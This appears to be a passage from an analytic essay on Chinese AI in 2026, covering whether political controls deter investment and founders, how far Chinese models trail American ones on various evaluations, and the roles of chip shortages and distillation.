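A fall in investment could have several causes, and the investment figures alone don't show which one is responsible. In the earlier example, the expected profit falls from $0.5 billion to $0.2 billion if investors see a one-in-five chance of seizure. It falls by the same amount if they expect no seizure but think a weak market will reduce the company's value from $3 billion to $2.4 billion.

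Investors had good reasons to be careful about the Chinese economy. Prior (2026) reports in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that a long property crash had badly weakened consumer spending. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that about $1 trillion of Chinese wealth left the country in 2025, the most since records began in 2006. Some of the people moving money abroad may have feared the government, but others were probably seeking better returns than Chinese property offered.

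The American investment ban of January 2025 also removed a major source of capital, regardless of what investors thought of the political risk. Chinese investors could still invest their own money, so a researcher could learn more about investors' fear from funds that raise yuan in China than from funds that raise dollars abroad.

Investors also need a way to get their money out. Cong Yonggang of Fosun Capital told a business forum that because going public is so difficult, he assumes any young company may have to be sold instead, and he asks his team to identify possible buyers before investing. The Manus order discouraged one group of buyers, so the risk of being unable to cash out is also partly political.

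China seems to have been especially short of very large investments in 2025. American companies raised 23 times as much money as Chinese ones, but only 12 times as many received funding for the first time. Investors' fear that success would attract officials' attention could explain this, but so could the ban on American investors, since few others can put billions of dollars into one company.

### The money came back in 2026

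Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan (about $44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to IT Juzi. If investors were worried about seizure, they should have been especially reluctant to fund frontier AI, since few technologies matter more to the state. Cong said that start-ups now sometimes give investors a deadline and quote different prices for signing within three days, a week or a month.

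The boom continued after the summer. Investment in AI and robotics reached more than 400 billion yuan in the first nine months, up 212% from the same period of 2025, according to 钛媒体's *前三季度中国股权投资市场投资超9300亿元，AI与机器人领域投资暴涨超200%*. Equity investment across all industries rose by only 27.5%, to 936 billion yuan. These figures imply that investment in everything else fell by more than a tenth, from about 606 billion yuan to 536 billion. This pattern fits a weak economy better than a fear that the state will take the most important technology, because investors put less money into other businesses and much more into AI.

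The figures come from the financial channel of China's state broadcaster, and they probably include state-backed investors. But individual deals show the same enthusiasm.

The most striking case is Moonshot, which was worth $4.3 billion at the end of December 2025, more than $20 billion in May and $30 billion in June, according to *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (李, 2026). Its annualized revenue had passed $200 million in April, so investors in May were paying roughly 100 times revenue. In July it sought $1 billion to $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of US$35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars.

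The Manus order came on April 27, in the middle of this rise. If it frightened Moonshot's investors, other news evidently mattered more to them, especially the success of Kimi K3 in July. An investor who expected to lose the company would hardly have paid more for it in May than in March, though its price might have risen even faster without the order.

DeepSeek's first outside investors accepted even stricter terms. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in June, including 20 billion from the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and 10 billion from Tencent, according to 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地*. Except for the state's AI fund, the outside investors got no voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years. The AI fund put in 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the total, although earlier reports had named a state fund as the lead investor.

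A five-year lock-up makes political risk hard to avoid. If the state had a 5% chance each year of seizing DeepSeek without payment, an investor would have only a 77% chance of still owning the shares after five years, and would need the company to grow about 29% more to make up for that. Investors still competed to get in, so they must have thought the risk was small or expected returns high enough to cover it. Some also had other reasons to invest. Tencent, for example, might value a close relationship with DeepSeek even if its shares do badly.

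By October, DeepSeek was raising at least another $12 billion, again with Tencent's support, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Demand for shares in Chinese AI companies has also been strong. Z.ai's market value was $66 billion in September, and Moonshot had filed to raise about $3 billion in Hong Kong, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

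These sums are still small by American standards, since OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025. But Moonshot and DeepSeek together raised about $13.6 billion (including Liang's own money) in the first seven months of 2026. That is more than Quid counted for all Chinese AI companies in 2025. American investors were barred throughout that time, so lifting the ban can't explain the recovery.

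Fear may still be deterring some investors and founders despite the boom. The most worried investors may already have left, and funding figures don't include people who never started a company. Money is also concentrating in the leading firms. Under the formula, this could happen because political risk had made weaker projects unprofitable, but investors everywhere have been favoring the largest AI companies, so there could be another reason.

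### Do founders move abroad to escape the state?

A founder can reduce the chance of seizure by building the company abroad. In the example, moving to Singapore might lower that chance from 20% to 5%. This would raise the expected profit by $225 million, so the move would be worthwhile if it cost less than that, including travel, lawyers, lost state support and the loss of engineers who refuse to go. If the owners could expect compensation for half the company's value after a seizure, moving would be worth half as much.

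Manus is the best-known company to have moved. Besides the American investment limits, Prior and JPMorganChase both mention access to global markets as a reason, and neither lists fear of seizure. These explanations come from outsiders, and founders with families and investors in China would have good reason not to say they feared its government. But American restrictions and foreign customers are enough to explain the move.

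Moonshot moved its legal home in the other direction, into mainland China. It originally had an overseas holding company, a structure Chinese start-ups have often used to raise foreign money. According to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, it dismantled this structure after Chinese regulators issued new rules, and became a mainland company so that it could list in Hong Kong. The move made the company easier for Beijing to control and harder for its owners to leave.

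Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, seems to have been thinking mainly about money. In a December 2025 letter, he told staff that Moonshot was in no hurry to go public because it could raise more from private investors than on the stock market. But eight months later it filed to list. By then K3 had brought in so many users that Moonshot was short of computing power, which is expensive. Yang might have been guarded even in a letter to staff, but the company's actions fit the reason he gave. A founder whose main worry was seizure would probably not have agreed to bring the company onshore.

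The 2026 controls could change these decisions. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, warns that the controls could erode confidence and speed up the capital flight they are supposed to prevent. Gordon expects more founders to start abroad now. Researchers could test this by counting the graduates of Chinese universities who set up AI companies in Singapore or London before and after April 2026. They would also have to ask the founders whether they chose those cities for customers, chips or American investors, since these are also good reasons to be there.

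### Do labs release their weights for protection?

Open release might be another defense against the state, because officials gain little by seizing a model that anyone can download, and the founders still have their staff and reputation. But the owners lose sales, because other companies can run the model and charge less for it.

Releasing a model is usually poor insurance against seizure. If a lab faces a one-in-five chance of seizure without compensation, keeping the model private gives its owners 80% of what they could expect in a safe country. Releasing it would make sense as protection only if that reduced the model's value by less than 20%. It also wouldn't stop officials from taking the next model before its release, or from banning the founders from travel.

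Labs have more obvious reasons to publish their weights. People close to Liang say he firmly believes AI should be open source so that everyone can benefit, and that he chose DeepSeek's investors carefully for this reason. The five-year lock-up was meant to keep out investors who wanted a quick profit. Liang was also paying for much of the work, so he could afford to give up some revenue. Other labs gain foreign users and developers by publishing their weights.

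A company can release a model's weights and still earn income from it. Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, and by September it was discussing deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host the model and share the revenue. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which also makes it far too large for most customers to run themselves. Still, Dina (2026) notes in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* that open-weight AI loses money, so investors are betting that Moonshot will eventually find a better way to charge for it.

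JPMorganChase describes Chinese companies becoming less open, releasing some models but offering their more advanced ones only as paid services. If labs published their weights mainly to protect themselves from the state, they should instead have become more open as Beijing tightened its controls. JPMorganChase attributes the change to pressure to earn money, safety concerns and the strategic value of the best models. Beijing has also discussed restricting foreigners' access to such models, so a lab that wanted to please officials might now release less.

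## How large is the gap with American models, and what else explains it?

In mid-2026, independent tests put the best Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best American models on public release. The gap was smaller on familiar benchmarks and larger on long, difficult tasks. The most common explanation is a shortage of computing power, and copying from American models helps explain why the gap isn't wider.

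### How many months behind?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published some of the most detailed comparisons of Chinese and American models. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, then eight months old. In July, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

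DeepSeek's own estimate for V4 was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on July 16 and made a much bigger impression. It took first place in a test where people vote for the result they prefer in front-end coding, which is building the part of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said K3 had reset the race overnight. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

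K3 did much worse on harder problems. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39% of the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some American models scored close to 90%. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

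Three other estimates are similar. The first comes from 70 narrow hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports. The second comes from the research group Epoch AI, which compares open-weight models, the best of which are now Chinese, with closed ones. DeepSeek's researchers made the third in internal discussions in October, which The Information reported and *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarized.

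| Source | Chinese models | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| DeepSeek, cited by CFR | DeepSeek V4 | The company's own comparison | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks in four fields | 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, cited by Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 | Overall judgment | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
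| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Combined index | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek researchers, cited by Parekh | Best Chinese models in October | Internal estimate | 3 to 6 months |

Most of these figures describe the gap around the time of a Chinese release, when it is near its smallest. If a model is six months behind on the day it appears and no Chinese lab releases a better one for three months, the gap grows to nine months. American labs have released stronger models since July, including OpenAI's GPT-6, and CAISI doesn't appear to have published a test of DeepSeek's newer V4.1.

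### Why the measures disagree

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as good as American models only two months older. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included two that weren't public, so no developer could have trained a model on their answers. On one set of school mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 later scored 42% on the same test.

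CAISI combines its results with a method borrowed from school exams, which gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The chance that a model solves a task is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI then converts the abilities to a points scale, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. That lead looks very different on easy and hard tasks:

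| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.6% | 5 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |

A benchmark made up mostly of easy tasks will therefore make two models look almost equal even if one is much more capable.

News reports often give the gap as a single percentage, which is even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's *AI Index*. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. When a percentage comes from a rating scale, it depends on where the scale starts. V4's score is 37% below GPT-5.5's on CAISI's scale, but if CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's score, the difference would shrink to 20% even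 though the models hadn't changed.

A gap in months is easier to understand, but people measure it in different ways. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three: comparing the Chinese model with the American model just above it, comparing it with the one just below it, or fitting smooth trend lines to both countries' results. The UK institute placed V4 Pro between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November. V4 Pro was therefore about eight months behind if compared with GPT-5, or about five if compared with Opus 4.5.

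Models can also improve more per month in some years than in others. Mowshowitz wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now." Epoch AI's index of overall capability suggests the same. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and leading Chinese models such as Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 145, a gap of about 9 points. Since January 2026, the average gap between closed and open-weight models has been 8 points. The two comparisons aren't identical, because some Chinese models are closed, but the difference in capability has hardly changed even though the gap in months seems to have shrunk.

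Reports from users also suggest that the gap grows with the length of the task. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026) relies mainly on downloads, developers' complaints and companies' accounts of using the models. It found Chinese models close to American ones on short tasks and conversation in Chinese, but more likely to lose track of information or go wrong in programming jobs lasting hours. It predicted that Chinese models would need another one to two years to catch up on such jobs. Government testers saw something similar when they asked models to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models step 28.5.

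Popularity is a poor guide to capability because many customers choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Xiaomi's MiMo models accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within a year of their launch, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Gul also argues that no single Chinese company may ever overtake OpenAI or Anthropic at everything, but that several could each lead in one area, as ByteDance has nearly done in video.

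All these comparisons can miss models that labs have not released publicly. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. On the same test of exploiting browser flaws, CAISI scored it at 57%, compared with 41% for the best publicly available American model in its comparison and 21% for GLM-5.2. The gap is therefore larger if restricted models are counted, at least in hacking. Chinese labs also have finished models waiting for approval, so comparing only released models could overstate or understate the gap.

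### The shortage of chips

The United States banned exports of the best AI chips to China in 2022. It also restricts China's access to the machines that print the finest circuits, so Chinese factories can't easily make equivalent chips.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Its best 2026 chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. From these two gaps, they conclude that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Huawei can partly compensate by linking thousands of weaker chips together, but the chips then spend more time waiting for data from one another.

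*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) found the same shortage at one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI used satellite images to count the cooling units on the site's roofs, since more cooling means more electricity and so more chips. It estimated that the site was running about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

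The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. We also can't infer China's total compute from one site, since Horinger had used only about 11% of Huawei's main AI chips by August.

Chinese labs also rent a great deal of computing power abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Avdeev 2026) cites a South China Morning Post forecast that foreign cloud services would give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about twelve times as much as Horinger has. According to Parekh, Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips this way, and those chips were vital to training K3. K3 is therefore only weak evidence that Chinese labs can do without American hardware.

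Washington has moved to close this route. Since November 19, data centers in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil have needed an American license to host advanced chips for Chinese users. Existing sites have a 90-day grace period. Moonshot has already abandoned a $150 million deal in Indonesia.

China trails by only a few months despite having much less compute. Heim, a compute specialist at RAND, explains this in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) by comparing chips to production lines. A company with fewer lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many products or experiment as much. Heim put the American compute advantage at about ten to one and still expected China to match the best American models that year. It didn't on Epoch AI's index, where every leading model since 2023 has been American.

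Figures for individual models support Heim's main point. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, yet Grok 4 scored only two points higher on the index. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Moonshot had four more months to learn from other labs. Even so, compute evidently isn't a simple limit on how good a single model can be. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips, and within weeks the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter.

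The shortage probably harms experiments more, because a lab with ten times as many chips can test ten times as many ideas at the same scale. That alone could explain the cautious choice of projects that Yao Shunyu described in Beijing.

### The chips Beijing turns away

Some of the chip shortage comes from Beijing's own choices. Parekh, citing The New York Times, writes that China has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy domestic ones. Officials had already pressed ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek over chips in 2025.

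It isn't clear how much compute China has lost because Beijing refused Nvidia's chips. American law already barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so Beijing was refusing weaker ones. On November 17, Nvidia announced that it was stopping sales to China altogether, so for now Beijing has little left to refuse.

Such a policy can slow a lab even if its researchers feel free to speak and its founder feels sure of keeping the company.

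### Copying from the leaders

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab sends the stronger model large numbers of questions, often through many accounts, and trains its own model on the answers. This can be much cheaper than paying experts to write examples or finding out by trial and error what good answers look like. A former ByteDance researcher called it a shortcut that lets Chinese labs avoid building their own supply of data, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

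In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In talks with the Americans that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Labs everywhere distill models, usually their own, and the practice isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

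People also disagree about how much distillation helps. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The most useful estimate comes from DeepSeek's researchers, who thought the gap could grow from the current three to six months to nine months if American companies cut off distillation completely. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper limit. If these estimates are right, distillation narrows the gap by roughly three to six months.

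Since September, American companies have been making it harder to train other models on their models' output. Chinese researchers say that text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models contains a hidden statistical fingerprint, and that accounts that look suspicious get worse answers.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may also help explain K3's uneven results. American companies block many hacking requests on their public models, so Moonshot would have plenty of good website code to copy from them but few examples of successful attacks. Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks Moonshot is closer to the frontier in the later stages of training than in the first, most expensive one.

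Distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a stronger model's answers, works only after someone else has built the stronger model. So catching up quickly this way is little evidence for or against the lab's ability to lead. Distillation frees up money and chips for original work, and the lab can train the copied model further by its own methods. But if the American labs stopped improving their models, a lab that relied mainly on distillation would soon have nothing new to copy.

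### Did the gap grow as political control tightened?

If fear holds back Chinese AI, the gap should grow when the state tightens its control. In 2026, officials extended travel approval requirements to private labs, made Meta give up Manus and gave themselves new powers to stop people leaving. The gap shrank by most measures over the same period.

In hacking, the UK institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in 2026. The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June, but was down to 9% in May and 6% in June. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been 4 to 14 months behind since 2023, and seven on average, so the recent figures are at the low end of that range.

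This is only weak evidence against the claim, because much else changed. Investors put far more money into Chinese labs in 2026, Moonshot rented Nvidia chips abroad, and Chinese labs could copy better answers from American models. Without the new controls, the gap might have shrunk even faster.

The controls are also too recent to have had much effect on the models people have tested. Moonshot released K3 less than three months after the Manus order, so it must have made most of the important decisions about the model before then. Any loss of researchers or students would take even longer to affect the models.

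A lab's success may also lead officials to tighten control. The first reported travel limits at DeepSeek came just after R1 made the company famous. If officials often respond to success this way, control and success will rise together even if control harms the labs.

The gap in months is a better test of whether the fear of seizure holds labs back than of whether self-censorship does, because a lab with very few new ideas can still follow the leader closely.

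The same problem will arise if the gap grows in 2027. People who blame politics will point to the controls of 2026, and others will point to the November chip rule and the crackdown on distillation. American companies also now use their own AI to speed up development of their next models, which CFR gives as another reason to expect a wider gap.

Comparing Chinese labs with each other would help separate these causes. If the chip rule is responsible, labs that rented most of their compute abroad, such as Moonshot, should fall behind first, and Meituan, which trained on Chinese chips, should lose little ground. If travel limits matter, labs whose staff need approval to travel should lose more people than labs with similar hardware and no such requirement.

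### What do experts and lab leaders blame?

Anthropic says compute is the main constraint on Chinese labs. It describes them as having world-class talent, cheap energy and plenty of data, and says they have stayed close only by getting around export controls and distilling American models. If Washington stopped both practices, Anthropic thinks the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It also argues that the advantage compounds, because a lab with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods.

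Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and the policies it recommends would hurt its rivals, so it has an interest in blaming a shortage that American policy can make worse for China's lag. The paper strongly criticizes the Communist Party's censorship and repression, but does not list either as a reason Chinese models are behind. It says that without the controls, China would have everything it needed to match or overtake America.

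Heim agrees that compute is America's main advantage, but expects it to affect how many copies of its best model a country can run more than how good that model is. The Huxiu article gives more weight to customers. It argues that American companies have users all over the world who give their models long, complicated jobs, and that the companies can train on what goes wrong. It mentions export controls mostly as a reason Chinese labs have concentrated on efficiency.

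Chinese lab leaders mostly attribute the gap to a shortage of chips. Anthropic reports that executives at the top labs call scarce compute a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company described the effect of getting American chips as "huge, really huge". Lin Junyang's estimate of the American lead in compute is consistent with this view, although Yao put more weight on the business environment and culture.

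Blaming chips is politically safe for Chinese executives, since it puts the fault on Washington. But Anthropic notes that Chinese officials and state media tend to say export controls don't work, so executives who complain about the controls are contradicting the official line. The executives also know the problem firsthand. After the November rule, a researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that many colleagues were thinking of giving up AI training altogether because of the new American restrictions.
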